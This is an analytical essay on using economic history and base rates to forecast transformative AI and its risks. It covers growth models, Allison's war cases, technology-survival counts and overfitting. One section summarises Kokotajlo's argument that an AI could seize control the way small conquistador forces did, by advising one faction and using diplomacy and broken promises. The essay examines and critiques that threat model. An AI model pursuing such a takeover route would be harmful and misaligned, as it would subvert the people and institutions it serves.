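Infinite output is impossible, and Roodman knows that such forecasts have a poor history. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and predicted, apparently as a joke, that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. But the population growth rate peaked in 1968 and had halved by 2020. Hanson also fitted an accelerating curve to his data, which became infinite in 2004. He rejected it because its average error was 10 percent, compared with less than 2 percent for his modes.

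Roodman still takes the shape of the curve seriously because it follows from ordinary growth theory. Suppose an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it invests enough to double all four. Doubling the labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling the technology doubles it again, to 4. With four times as much to invest, the next generation adds four units of each input, raising each from 2 to 6. Tripling the inputs raises output ninefold, to 36. Standard models avoid this acceleration by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, however rich the society is.

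The random term is Roodman's main addition. In his model, chance affects growth at every moment, with lasting effects. A plague shrinks the economy and slows its later growth, while a lucky run of inventions speeds it up. When he simulated twenty histories from 10,000 BCE, one exploded before 3000 BCE and others had not exploded by 5000 CE. Across many such simulations, the median explosion came in 1527. Simulations starting from actual output in 2019 gave the median of 2047, with a 95 percent confidence range of 16 years either side and almost no chance that the explosion never happens.

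That range describes how precisely the data determine the median year. It is not a prediction interval, which would be wider because actual explosions would be more spread out. Roodman also points out that his simulations leave out uncertainty about the model's structure. This is probably the larger omission, since an analyst who used Hanson's modes on much the same history would not get a date of 2047.

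Roodman's test of the model is more thorough than Hanson's. For each date back to 1600, this rolling-origin test fitted the model only to earlier data and simulated thousands of paths to that date. If the model were right, the percentiles of the 14 actual values within the simulations should have been spread evenly from 0 to 100. But output was at the 95th percentile in 1820 and above the 90th in 1870 and 1913, and all four values since 1990 were low. If the model were correct, the chance of three values in a row above the 90th percentile somewhere among 14 would be about 1 percent.

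Roodman concluded that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past, and that his model is not flexible enough for an event as large and sudden as the industrial revolution. The misses since 1990 matter more for the forecast, because they are the most recent and all suggest that 2047 is too early. The test shows that the model is poorly calibrated, but not whether it forecasts better than a naive baseline such as constant growth, because Roodman did not compare their errors.

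Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, the technical version, presents the model as an outside view, a projection from the general record that ignores present circumstances. He uses it to challenge the reasonable expectation that world growth will settle at 2.5 percent a year or less, not as a literal forecast. When he added natural resources to a version without randomness, output exploded and then collapsed as the resources ran out. He concluded that the human economy is unstable and could either explode or collapse.

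### One history, two futures

Both models fit the past well, but their forecasts for the next twenty years are very different. Hanson's preferred version has an average error of 1.7 percent, and actual output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of Roodman's simulated histories.

| | Hanson's preferred version | Roodman's fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| What sets the growth rate | The leading growth mode | The size of the economy, plus chance |
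| What the industrial revolution was | A new mode replacing farming | A fast stretch of one long acceleration |
| Doubling time in 2035 | About 12 years, if no new mode has started | About 4 years |
| Doubling time in 2045 | About 11 years, if no new mode has started | About 8 months |

If the world economy grows at an ordinary pace through the 2030s, that will count heavily against Roodman's curve but give almost no evidence about whether one of Hanson's modes is coming. In Hanson's worked example, a new mode raises the growth rate, relative to its usual value, by less than half a percent in 2040 and by 6 percent in 2041, changes too small to notice among normal fluctuations. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. A forecast like this is very hard to refute because it predicts ordinary growth for every year except the last few.

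The part of Hanson's model that covers the industrial mode is easier to check. His preferred version implies that world output would grow about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, and the plain sum of modes implies about 2.4-fold. According to Roodman's figures, output only doubled. Both versions were therefore too high, though the plain sum, which Hanson liked less, was again closer. Roodman's own model has also been too high since 1990.

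### How good are the ancient data?

Nobody measured world output, or even world population, for most of the period these models cover. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose historical population figures are among the most widely used, acknowledged that they had occasionally "just pulled numbers out of the sky."

*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel 2020) examines the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 claim that growth has sped up in proportion to the size of the economy ever since the first farmers. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all derive from one speculative paragraph in an older book. Garfinkel also fitted an equation like Roodman's to population data up to 1700 and got an exponent between about −0.2 and 0.5. Since that range includes zero, the data before industrialisation are compatible with no acceleration. He thinks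 a single rise in growth rates, in the centuries around the industrial revolution, is at least as likely as Kremer's account.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who discussed the post with Garfinkel, conceded much of the point about data. His arithmetic shows how much can depend on the population estimate for AD 1. If population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same rate over the preceding ten thousand years would have produced about 13,000-fold growth, turning Roodman's 4 million people into 52 billion by the time of the Roman Empire. So growth must have been slower before AD 1 than after it. But if the estimate for AD 1 is too low and population only doubled by 1700, the same calculation gives about 100-fold growth, or 400 million people, which is no longer absurd. The evidence for acceleration before 1500 then mostly disappears.

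Christiano did not think this favoured separate modes. Bad data make both explanations less certain, and a model with three modes has more parameters to adjust, so it ought to fit better even if it is wrong. He found that growth accelerated fairly continuously after 1500, the period with the best data, and that three exponentials fitted that period terribly. Garfinkel replied that a transition lasting a few centuries need not look like a sum of exponentials. He also cited historical evidence other than output figures. Farming societies got nearly all their energy from plants and animals, few people could read, and organised research hardly existed. He found it hard to believe that one equation with fixed parameters could describe both those societies and industrial ones.

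Roodman replied that Garfinkel had often tested the wrong thing. Kremer's claim requires an exponent of 1, but any exponent above zero eventually leads to an explosion, and Garfinkel accepted the correction. Roodman also objected that verbal accounts of revolutions never specify how large their errors should be, so no data could count against them. This complaint is fair, and Roodman deserves credit for making his own model precise enough to fail its test. After it failed, he conceded that "growth accelerations may be best seen as episodic."

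They agreed more about the future than about the past. Garfinkel thought that a forecaster who knew only that growth had jumped twice should put the chance of at least one more jump above 50 percent, but this forecast gives no date. Karnofsky's *A note on historical economic growth* treats as undisputed only that the period since the industrial revolution has been far shorter than the earlier ones, with far faster growth. Both kinds of model start from that fact, and the older data are too poor for anyone to choose between them.

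### Was industrialisation one event?

The industrial revolution is the best-documented of the past accelerations, but researchers disagree about whether it broke from the earlier trend. In *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020), the research group AI Impacts plotted doubling times against world output and found the industrial revolution almost exactly on trend, though they called their analysis very crude. Roodman's test put it well above trend. World totals may be the wrong measure, because industry reached different countries at different times and a global average blurs the change.

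England has much better records. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimated its productivity, meaning output for a given amount of land, labour and capital, from 1250 to 1870. They worked from wages and population, which are among the best-measured series for the period. When land is fixed, more workers mean lower wages, and in its simplest form the relation is

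log wage = constant + log productivity − α × log population

The number α measures how strongly a larger population pushes wages down. The estimate comes from the Black Death, which killed a large share of the population within a few years for reasons unrelated to wages. Once α is known, any change in wages that population does not explain must come from productivity.

Between 1300 and 1450 plagues halved England's population and wages rose. Then the population recovered and wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly back to their 1300 levels. Productivity can't have grown much in those three centuries, or wages would have ended up higher. Over the following decades wages and population rose together. The full model gives zero productivity growth before 1600, about 2 percent a decade from 1600 to 1800, and about 5 percent a decade from 1810 to 1860.

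On these figures, industrialisation was at least two events. Productivity growth began about two centuries before steam power transformed the economy, and it was modest. Output surged later largely because coal replaced energy from wood, fodder and other products of the land, so a shortage of land no longer held the economy back. When Bouscasse and colleagues assumed that land had stayed as important to production as before, they estimated productivity growth after 1800 at 16 percent a decade. The size of the break in productivity growth therefore depends on whether the analyst counts the reduced dependence on land as part of that growth or separately.

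The study does not settle whether growth moved through distinct modes or accelerated smoothly. It assumes a break in 1810 and one earlier break, and estimates only the date of the earlier one, so it would find breaks even if growth had sped up gradually. The simplest version of its model gives a 59 percent probability that the earlier break came before 1640 and a 73 percent probability that it came before 1680. The estimate of zero growth before 1600 is also uncertain enough to be consistent with the 0.4 percent a decade that Kremer's population figures imply for 1200 to 1500. And England was one small country, whose productivity could jump without any jump in the world total.

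The finding about land may be more useful for AI forecasts. The essay *Explosive growth from substitution* argues that labour limits growth today as land did then, and that growth could explode if AI removes that limit. An analyst who accepts this can measure how much human labour is still needed to produce AI, from chip factories to power stations, and track whether it falls. The essay's author knew of no serious attempt to do so. Such measurements could show how far AI has removed the labour limit, which a curve fitted to ancient population figures cannot show.

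The number of events also matters for Hanson's method because it changes the sample. His plain sum of modes already splits industrialisation in two: one mode doubles every 58 years and leads from 1730, and the other doubles every 15 years and leads from 1903. These are world figures, so the dates differ from England's. The speed-up ratios become 267, 15 and 3.9, and their geometric mean implies that the next mode would double about every seven months instead of every 12 days. Although there are now three ratios instead of two, the 95 percent interval for the next one is wider, running from about 1/1,900 to 1.2 million.

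## Which past events count as precedents for AI risk?

The growth record may suggest when a transformation would happen, but not whether it would be dangerous. To estimate the danger, some analysts study conquests in which a few hundred soldiers overthrew an empire, some study wars between rising and established powers, and others point to the many technologies humanity has survived.

Each approach can be summarized as a count of past cases. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, describes three small European forces that set out to seize huge regions, and all three succeeded. Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, lists 16 cases in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and 12 of them ended in war. None of five world-changing innovations, from writing to the internet, has ended humanity.

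The base rates are therefore 100, 75 and 0 percent, but with so few cases the true chance could be far from the observed share. Suppose that every case in a class has the same chance p of the event. Then

- probability of three in three = p³
- probability of none in five = (1 − p)⁵

If the probability p were 29 percent, three attempts would all succeed only 2.5 percent of the time, so a standard two-sided 95 percent interval excludes any lower value. If p were 45 percent, five cases would all pass without the event only 5 percent of the time, so 45 percent is the one-sided 95 percent upper bound. The table gives both versions because the cutoff is 2.5 percent for a two-sided interval and 5 percent for a one-sided bound.

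| Count | Observed share | Two-sided 95% interval | One-sided 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 conquests in 3 attempts | 100% | 29% to 100% | At least 37% |
| 12 wars in 16 rivalries | 75% | 48% to 93% | At least 52% |
| 0 extinctions in 5 technologies | 0% | 0% to 52% | At most 45% |

A common approximation gives a range of 51 to 90 percent for the rivalries, so Allison's list supports no estimate more precise than roughly 50 to 90 percent.

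All this assumes that the cases are independent, and that they are comparable to one another and to AI. If the cases influenced one another, the intervals should be wider. If the analyst picked cases because of how they turned out, the intervals may be centered on the wrong values.

### Three conquests

Kokotajlo wrote *Cortes Pizarro and Afonso as precedents for takeover* to rebut a claim he had heard from others who think about AI, that an AI could take over the world only if it had more power than the rest of the world combined. His counterexamples come from the early sixteenth century. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about one soldier for every thousand available to the Aztec capital. Francisco Pizarro conquered the Inca empire with a similarly small force. He invited the emperor Atahualpa to a meeting, ambushed him, collected a ransom and executed him despite the ransom. Afonso de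 Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand European soldiers, seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean so that Portugal could control the trade.

Kokotajlo thinks these victories depended on skill in strategy and diplomacy, which the invaders had gained from earlier conquests, and are not explained by better weapons. The invaders knew which promises they could break and which local enemies of the empire would join them. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them and left. If he is right, an AI might not need futuristic weapons either. It could advise one human faction, help it win, and end up in charge.

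The main objection was that smallpox and other Old World infections had devastated the Americas, so the conquistadors may have defeated societies that were already collapsing. Kokotajlo replied that disease did not help Afonso in Asia. He also argued that when one side is thousands of times bigger, even a 90 percent loss of strength leaves an enormous gap to explain. His critics thought that a society that loses most of its people also loses its chain of command, and therefore far more than 90 percent of its power. For a while Kokotajlo added the caveat that such conquests happen "in times of chaos & disruption", but he withdrew it after reading three histories. Historians haven't settled on a single cause. A Macmillan history textbook attributes the Spanish victories to a combination of factors, including the conquistadors' audacity and military superiority.

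Afonso is a weaker example than the other two in one respect, since he mostly took ports and did not conquer whole civilisations. But he is the only one of the three for whom disease is not a rival explanation, so the argument depends heavily on him.

The 29 percent lower limit on the probability of takeover would require three attempts chosen without regard to their success, and Kokotajlo did not choose them that way. He knew about Cortés and Pizarro because they won. He then wanted a third example, guessed that a similar story must exist from around the same time, and found Afonso. His guess was a sort of prediction, and it was correct, but a search for similar stories will not turn up the failures. Pánfilo de Narváez led several hundred men into Florida in 1528, and four of them eventually reached Mexico. Afonso himself failed to take Aden, at the entrance to the Red Sea, in 1513. Adding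 just these two attempts gives three successes in five, with an interval of 15 to 95 percent.

Kokotajlo anticipated the charge of cherry-picking, pointing out that the Aztec and Inca empires were the largest in the Americas and that the Portuguese had no region comparable to the Indian Ocean where they could have failed. That makes luck a less likely explanation, but the three conquests were not independent. The invaders all came from two neighbouring kingdoms within about a generation, and Pizarro seems to have copied Cortés. If some feature of Spain and Portugal in 1500 explains the victories, the three cases are closer to one case than to three.

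Most of these objections don't affect his conclusion, which is only that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region quickly. One genuine example is enough to show that. The failed attempts would matter if he were estimating how often it happens. There are also examples of the opposite, such as Japan, which faced Western powers with far better technology in the 1850s and modernised without being conquered.

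### Twelve wars in sixteen rivalries

Allison named his theory after Thucydides, the Greek historian who blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on Athens's rise and the fear it caused in Sparta. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* applies the idea to the past five hundred years, from Portugal and Spain in the 1490s to Germany's rise after reunification. Allison was concerned with China and the United States, and an analyst who expects AI to shift power quickly between them might take his 75 percent as a starting point for the risk of war.

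Graham Allison's team tried to avoid choosing its Thucydides's Trap cases by their outcome. According to the Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology*, they searched standard histories for every competition between a major rising power and a major ruling power since 1500, and used *The New Cambridge Modern History* to resolve disagreements. They counted a conflict as a war if it killed at least a thousand people a year. They argued that the usual worries about selection bias did not apply, because they wanted the complete set of cases rather than a sample.

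That argument works only if someone can say what belongs in the complete set, and the team acknowledged that there is no agreed measure of national power. In a replication study, graduate students and faculty at New York University noted that the project never formally defines "rising" or "ruling". Several of the histories the team consulted are also books about war, including Robert Gilpin's *War and Change in World Politics* and Jack Levy's *War in the Modern Great Power System*. Such books are less likely to cover rivalries that faded without war.

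In Van Jackson's *Book Review Roundtable*, Rosemary Foot, who studies international relations at Oxford, asks why the list omits Japan. Japan became the world's second-largest economy, and by 1990 some 68 percent of Americans considered its economic threat greater than the Soviet military threat, but no war followed. The list also omits the cases in which China, Germany and Japan overtook the Soviet Union in economic size. Foot cites Steve Chan's observation that the American economy had overtaken Britain's by the 1870s. If historians had treated the United States as the main challenger from then on, Germany's later rise past Britain would not have qualified as a case.

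Neville Morley, a classicist at Exeter, objects to how Allison's team coded the cases it included. The team presents the First World War as mainly a contest between Britain and Germany, although many historians give more weight to Germany's fear of Russia. (The case file does discuss that fear, as a second rivalry within the same case.) Morley finds it even less plausible to treat Britain and France as a single ruling power facing Germany in the 1990s. More generally, he complains that Allison describes past events in the theory's terms and then treats those descriptions as confirmation of it.

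The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *There is no Thucydides Trap* (2017) cites the classicists Donald Kagan and Ernst Badian as having proved that the trap isn't in Thucydides. Morley, who was also critical of Allison's method, thought this went too far, since Kagan's disagreement with Thucydides can't show that no such pattern exists. For a forecaster, the effect of the disputed cases on the count matters much more than what Thucydides meant.

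| Version of the list | Wars and cases | Share ending in war | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 12 of 16 | 75% | 48% to 93% |
| Without Germany in the 1990s | 12 of 15 | 80% | 52% to 96% |
| Overlapping wars merged | 8 of 12 | 67% | 35% to 90% |
| Foot's four peaceful examples added | 12 of 20 | 60% | 36% to 81% |

Removing the German case that Morley doubts raises the share of wars, because that case was peaceful, while adding Foot's examples lowers it. None of these changes alone moves the estimate outside the original interval, so the historians have not shown that Allison's figure is far too high. Their objections do show that the uncertainty is wider than the calculated interval, since people who agree on the history can get anything from 60 to 80 percent.

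The merged version combines overlapping cases. Three consecutive cases in the unmerged list involve the Hapsburgs, the dynasty that ruled Spain and much of central Europe. Two of these were closely linked, because France asked the Ottoman Empire for help against the Hapsburgs after losing to them in the 1520s. The list also counts the Second World War twice, once for Germany and once for Japan, and that war grew partly out of the First World War. Treating the Hapsburg cases as one and the world wars as one leaves 12 cases.

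Applying the formula for effective sample size is less arbitrary. If outcomes have a correlation of 0.2 with each other, 16 cases carry as much information as 16 ÷ (1 + 15 × 0.2), or four, independent cases. Three wars in four independent cases would give an interval of 19 to 99 percent for the chance of war. Nobody knows the real correlation, but it doesn't have to be large to make the count nearly useless.

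Cases spread across five centuries are also hard to compare. In Allison's list, 12 of the 14 rivalries before 1945 ended in war and neither of the two since then did. If the date made no difference, the chance that both of the latest cases would be among the four peaceful ones is (4/16) × (3/15), or 5 percent. This is suggestive but weak evidence that the date matters, and nuclear weapons are an obvious explanation. According to the case file, most historians credit them with keeping the Cold War from becoming a direct war. If that is right, the wars of the Hapsburgs should get little weight in a forecast about two nuclear powers, which leaves hardly any cases to base it on.

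A case study from the National Defense University concludes that Allison's trap fails as a predictive tool because leaders decide whether a clash of interests becomes a war. But a frequency can be useful even when every event in it involves a choice. Insurers, for example, can predict the number of car accidents without knowing what each driver will do, although they have data on millions of drivers and Allison's trap is based on far fewer cases.

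### No technology has ended humanity

People who think fears about AI are overblown often point out that humanity has survived every technology so far. Makrehchi (2025) comes close to this argument in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, which lists seven great upheavals and concludes that societies eventually absorbed them all into new institutions. Five are technological: writing, the printing press, the Industrial Revolution, nuclear weapons and the internet. The others are the Black Death and the Columbian Exchange, the movement of people, crops and diseases between the Old World and the Americas after 1492. Makrehchi expects societies to be able to govern AI's typical effects, but thinks it could still cause a catastrophe.

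Makrehchi lists the Columbian Exchange, which includes the conquests of Mexico and Peru, as an upheaval that the world absorbed. Kokotajlo uses those conquests as precedents for takeover. Both descriptions are accurate, since humanity survived and the Aztec state did not. An analyst therefore has to define what counts as a disaster, and for whom, before counting cases.

If the disaster is human extinction, observing no extinctions in five cases is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a risk of up to 45 percent per technology. Getting that upper bound below 1 percent would take 299 cases without an extinction. As a rule of thumb, the bound is about 3 divided by the number of cases. Laplace's rule, applied to the original five cases, gives a risk of 1/7, or about 14 percent, for the next technology.

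Nobody believes that writing had a 45 percent chance of killing everyone, or even a 14 percent chance. We know this because we understand what writing does, and counting past technologies adds nothing to that knowledge. The same knowledge makes writing a poor precedent for a technology that might be able to kill everyone. Of Makrehchi's five technologies, only nuclear weapons could plausibly have ended humanity within a few years. Counting only that case leaves one technology without an extinction, which is compatible with any risk up to 95 percent.

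Counting years helps a little, since 81 years with nuclear weapons gives an upper bound of about 3.6 percent on the annual risk. But the years are not independent, because the same governments, weapons and treaties carry over from one year to the next.

No historian could record a human extinction, so the historical record would also show zero extinctions whether the danger had been small or large. If a thousand copies of human history each invented the same five technologies, about 951 would survive with a 1 percent chance of extinction per technology, and about 31 would survive with a 50 percent chance. Historians in every surviving copy would count zero extinctions from the five technologies.

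Philosophers disagree about what she should conclude. If she treats her own existence as something that might not have happened, then it is evidence for the safer world, by 951 to 31, and her count is ordinary evidence. If she takes her existence for granted, because only survivors can ask the question, she learns nothing from the count. More history would not resolve this, because the dispute is about how to reason from the record.

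Catastrophes that leave survivors don't raise the problem in the same way. People lived to write about the Black Death, the fall of the Aztecs and both world wars, so a forecaster can count disasters of that size more reliably. But she must still extrapolate from disasters that killed a large share of a population to one that would kill everyone, and the historical record can't show her how to do that.

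### Where should AI be filed?

Suppose an insurer wants to know the chance that a fifty-year-old man who smokes and runs marathons will die within ten years. Smokers his age have one death rate and marathon runners have another, and the insurer can't tell from the statistics which rate to use. The insurer could look only at smokers who run marathons, but may find very few. Statisticians call this the reference class problem.

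For AI, the choice is between classes that barely overlap.

| AI as a case of | Typical precedents | What they suggest |
|---|---|---|
| A general-purpose technology | Steam, electricity, computers | Decades of adoption, with disruption but no extinction |
| A new dominant species | The spread of modern humans | Poor prospects for the species that lose their position |
| A weapon | Nuclear weapons | A continuing risk of disaster, which depends on who controls it |
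| A failed prediction | Earlier forecasts of imminent AI or of the end of the world | Nothing dramatic soon |

The evidence in each row has its own weaknesses. Every other human species disappeared after ours spread, but researchers still argue about how much our ancestors caused this. Every past forecast of the end of the world has been wrong, but we could not have observed anything else, because nobody would have survived a correct one.

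A forecaster could try to avoid choosing by giving each class a weight. Suppose she gives general-purpose technologies a weight of 70 percent and a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, weapons a weight of 20 percent and a 5 percent chance, and new species a weight of 10 percent and a 60 percent chance. (All these numbers are invented.) Her overall estimate is

0.7 × 1% + 0.2 × 5% + 0.1 × 60% = 7.7%

More than three quarters of her estimate comes from the class she considers least apt. If she halves that class's weight from 10 to 5 percent and gives the other 5 points to general-purpose technologies, her estimate falls to 4.75 percent. Two people could agree on every frequency and still disagree widely about the risk, because the historical record doesn't determine how much weight each class should get.

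### The argument over slow transitions

The best-developed case for treating AI as a general-purpose technology concerns how fast such technologies spread. In 2024 Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, argued that big technological transitions are slow. Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712 to pump water out of mines. Steam took more than fifty years to become common in factories, and inventors took about a hundred to build steamships and locomotives. Early engines were too heavy, wasted fuel and could only push back and forth. Two centuries after Newcomen, farmers still ploughed with horses. Railways had at first increased the demand for horses, because people and goods still had to get from the station to their destination.

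The economic benefits took longer still. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts, whose work the IMF (2025) summarises, found that steam raised productivity noticeably only after 1830, partly because the industries that used it were at first a small fraction of the economy. Electricity was also slow to raise productivity. Factory owners gained little by replacing one big steam engine with one big electric motor. The large gains came about fifty years after electric motors appeared, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work.

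Crawford guessed that AI would take decades to spread, because farming took thousands of years and industry took centuries. This extrapolates from two cases, as Hanson's growth modes do, and the same caution applies.

Crawford's critics mostly accepted his history but disputed whether steam and electricity were the right precedents for AI. One proposed comparing AI to an educated immigrant. She may need some months of training, but she can already read, learn on the job and find work where she is useful, so a country doesn't need decades to redesign its economy around her. Steam and electricity are good precedents if AI systems remain tools that people have to learn to use. But if AI can replace a worker outright, an employer can switch as soon as it is good enough, and it might even do the engineering needed to install itself. Another critic pointed out that "decades" isn't very reassuring,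 because on Crawford's own estimate human labour could lose most of its economic value by the time a child born in 2024 finished graduate school.

The dispute about speed is also partly about when the transition began. A fifty-year transition would be well under way if it began with the neural networks of the early 2010s, but mostly still ahead if it began with ChatGPT in 2022.

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor gave the argument its most influential form in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful applications, and adoption by people and organisations, each of which happens at its own speed. They expect the economic and social transformation to take decades, even if the methods improve quickly.

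Narayanan and Kapoor's follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), stresses the difference between deployment and diffusion. A company can deploy a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but the technology has diffused only when people use it regularly for things that matter. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of its users used them on a given day. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore don't think that a disappointing new model supports their view or that an impressive one refutes it.

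That makes the view hard to test with news about AI capabilities, but figures on use should bear on it, and so far they give some support to both sides. Generative AI reached about 53 percent of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Surveys collected in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* put US adoption at 62 percent in May 2026. Only about a quarter of those users, or roughly 15 percent of the population surveyed, used it every day. Executives in seven countries expected a net 4 percent of firms to go from using no AI to using some over the next three years. AI has spread faster among people than electricity did, but many of its users still use it lightly.

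Even if AI is adopted slowly, it doesn't follow that AI is a normal technology. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens accepts that the impacts may be gradual at first, but objects to inferring that AI is therefore continuous with past technologies, and so "normal". A force that takes forty years to displace human workers could still be unlike anything before it. Slow adoption would reduce the risk by giving governments more time to respond, but how long the steam engine took to spread is not evidence about what a more capable AI would do once it was widely adopted.

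Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems learn to improve themselves. They still doubt that self-improvement would remove outside obstacles, such as regulation and the time organisations need to change. So the crux is whether those obstacles depend on people, and will therefore keep slowing AI down, or whether AI can take over the work of overcoming them.

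A forecaster who has decided that AI is a normal technology still faces the reference class problem, because they have to choose which technology to compare it to. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, the economists Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) ask whether AI is more like the light bulb, the dynamo or the microscope. The light bulb raised productivity growth only until everyone had one. The dynamo led to a long series of further inventions, and the microscope made research more productive, so their effects on growth lasted longer.

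### When the pattern has already ended

Forecasts that resolve within months show how past frequencies can mislead. *History doesn't repeat itself as often as LLMs think* (2026), from FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasting systems, describes three failures by agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

| Question about late 2025 | Past pattern | Agent's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
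| Would the EU amend its nuclear sanctions on Iran again by the end of the year? | An amendment every two to three months | 95% | No amendment |
| Would Argentina's peso lose at least 8% by the end of the year? | A fall of 6.5% in five days | 85% | It lost about 5% |
| Would at least 1.3 million people vote in New York's mayoral election? | No turnout that high since 2001 | 25% | 2.2 million voted |

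The average Brier score is 0.73, against 0.25 for a forecaster who says 50 percent every time.

The sanctions forecast is the most instructive. The EU had amended the sanctions in February, April, July and September, and the agent expected the amendments to continue at that pace. But the September package was a complete overhaul, timed to meet a legal deadline in October, and once it was done there was no reason for another. The agent had found all this in its research and noted that the package might reduce the need for further action, but it dismissed the point because a long pause would contradict the established pattern. When FutureSearch reran the question, the agent again gave a probability of 95 percent.

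In New York, turnout had been low because elections were uncompetitive, and the primaries excluded about 1.4 million voters not registered with a party. In 2025 an independent candidate was courting those voters. The peso had been falling in the days before an election that the government was expected to win, and it rallied about 10 percent the day after the government won. In each case, the agent could have seen that the cause of the pattern was about to change.

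FutureSearch does not say how often this happens. The three examples come from a search through failed forecasts, so, like a list of successful conquests, they were selected by outcome. A forecaster who correctly assigns 95 percent probabilities will still be wrong about one time in twenty, and anyone who looks only at those misses will conclude that she was overconfident. The author reports seeing this mistake more often than its opposite. That impression is some evidence, but it is not a measured rate.

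A more systematic study, *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), tested agents built on eight leading models with 287 questions from nine fields. On about a quarter of the questions, the agents did worse on average than a constant forecast of 50 percent. The study identifies three kinds of error: trusting unofficial reports over newer official statements, following a public consensus that turned out to be wrong, and applying correct evidence to the wrong case. None of these is excessive faith in history, though the last resembles choosing a bad reference class.

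### Why forecasters still use base rates

Forecasters still have reason to look at the past. FutureSearch itself says that good forecasters usually start from what happened the last few times. The strongest evidence that this helps comes from the Good Judgment Project, the team that won a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes how the project recruited thousands of volunteers and randomly assigned some of them to a one-hour training module, which taught the outside view, probabilistic reasoning and ways to avoid common biases. The trained volunteers made more accurate forecasts than the untrained ones.

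The experiment can't separate the benefit of base rates from that of the rest of the training. Its questions were also mostly about political and economic events in the near future, for which a forecaster can often find dozens of fairly similar cases. Applying the result to a forecast based on three conquistadors would be a stretch. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, Kokotajlo similarly complained that people had come to use "outside view" for many things besides counting how often similar events occurred. He suggested dropping the phrase and naming the actual method. Otherwise people can end up trusting a loose analogy because a different method has done well in experiments.

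For AI risk, a base rate is most useful for testing extreme claims. Someone who thinks a great-power war is almost impossible has to explain why the 12 wars on Allison's list don't apply, and nuclear weapons are a serious answer. Someone who is sure that AI will transform every workplace within two years has to explain why it won't be delayed as electric motors were, which took half a century to benefit factories. She might answer that AI can redesign a workplace by itself, which is a claim others can check. Factory owners had to wait for people to work out new layouts, train staff and replace old buildings. If firms that adopt AI still depend on people for those jobs, the electrical timetable remains a reasonable guide. If they hand the jobs to AI and change much faster, the cause of the old delay is gone, and a forecaster who keeps using the old frequency will make the same mistake as the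 agent that kept expecting new sanctions.

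## Why does a model fitted to few cases look better than it is?

A base rate is a single number estimated from past cases, while a fitted equation has several, a weight for each predictor plus a constant. Each extra number lets the equation match the old cases more closely, even if its predictor has nothing to do with the outcome.

Even a simple average, which uses no predictors, can look more accurate than it is. Suppose a certain kind of technology takes 40 years on average to raise productivity, with wide random variation, and an analyst has seen only two cases, which took 46 and 54 years. Her estimate, the average of the two, is 50 years. It misses each case by 4 years, while the true average of 40 misses them by 6 and 14. Her estimate fits these cases better because she calculated it from them. For the next case, it will be ten years too high on average.

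Least squares does the same with weights. Each outcome mixes a lasting pattern with noise, which is everything about the case that the predictors don't capture, and least squares can't separate the two. *The Parameters of Cross-Validation* (Herzberg, 1969) describes the resulting equation as fitted to the idiosyncrasies of the sample. Adding a predictor never makes the fit to the old cases worse, because least squares can always give it a weight of zero. If an analyst adds two columns of random numbers to the first table of five technologies, she has four weights and a constant to choose, which is enough for the equation to match all five lags exactly.

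### How large is the gap?

Let n be the number of cases, k the number of predictors, and s² the noise variance, which is the average squared miss of someone who knew the true weights. For least squares with a constant, the expected squared errors are

- in-sample error = s²(n − k − 1) ÷ n
- out-of-sample error = s²(n + 1)(n − 2) ÷ (n(n − k − 2))

The first formula is the standard result that each estimated number fits one case's worth of noise. *Predictive Power and Efficient Sample Size in Linear Regression Models* (Ma, 2023) gives the second formula and credits it to a 1967 paper by Kerridge.

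With eight cases and three predictors, the in-sample error is (4 ÷ 8)s², or 0.5s². The out-of-sample error is [(9 × 6) ÷ (8 × 3)]s², or 2.25s², which is four and a half times as large. A model with exactly the right weights would still have an error of s², so an in-sample error of half that is a sign that the model has fitted noise.

The gap has two parts. If new cases had exactly the same predictor values as the old ones, the expected error would be 1.5s². Statisticians call the part of the gap up to that figure optimism. It arises because the analyst tests the equation on the data she used to fit it, as Luan, Lee and Zhu (2021) explain in *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression*. The other 0.75s² arises because a new case has its own predictor values, at which errors in the weights can add more to the prediction error.

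For five cases and two predictors, as in the technology table, the formulas give an expected mean squared miss of 0.4s² on the old cases and 3.6s² on a new one. The equation's squared misses on the table's five cases add up to 84, which implies a noise variance, s², of 84 ÷ 2 = 42. Its typical miss on those cases is about 4 years. For a new case, the formula implies a typical miss of about 12 years, averaged over the possible sets of scores, and the equation missed the motor car by 17 years.

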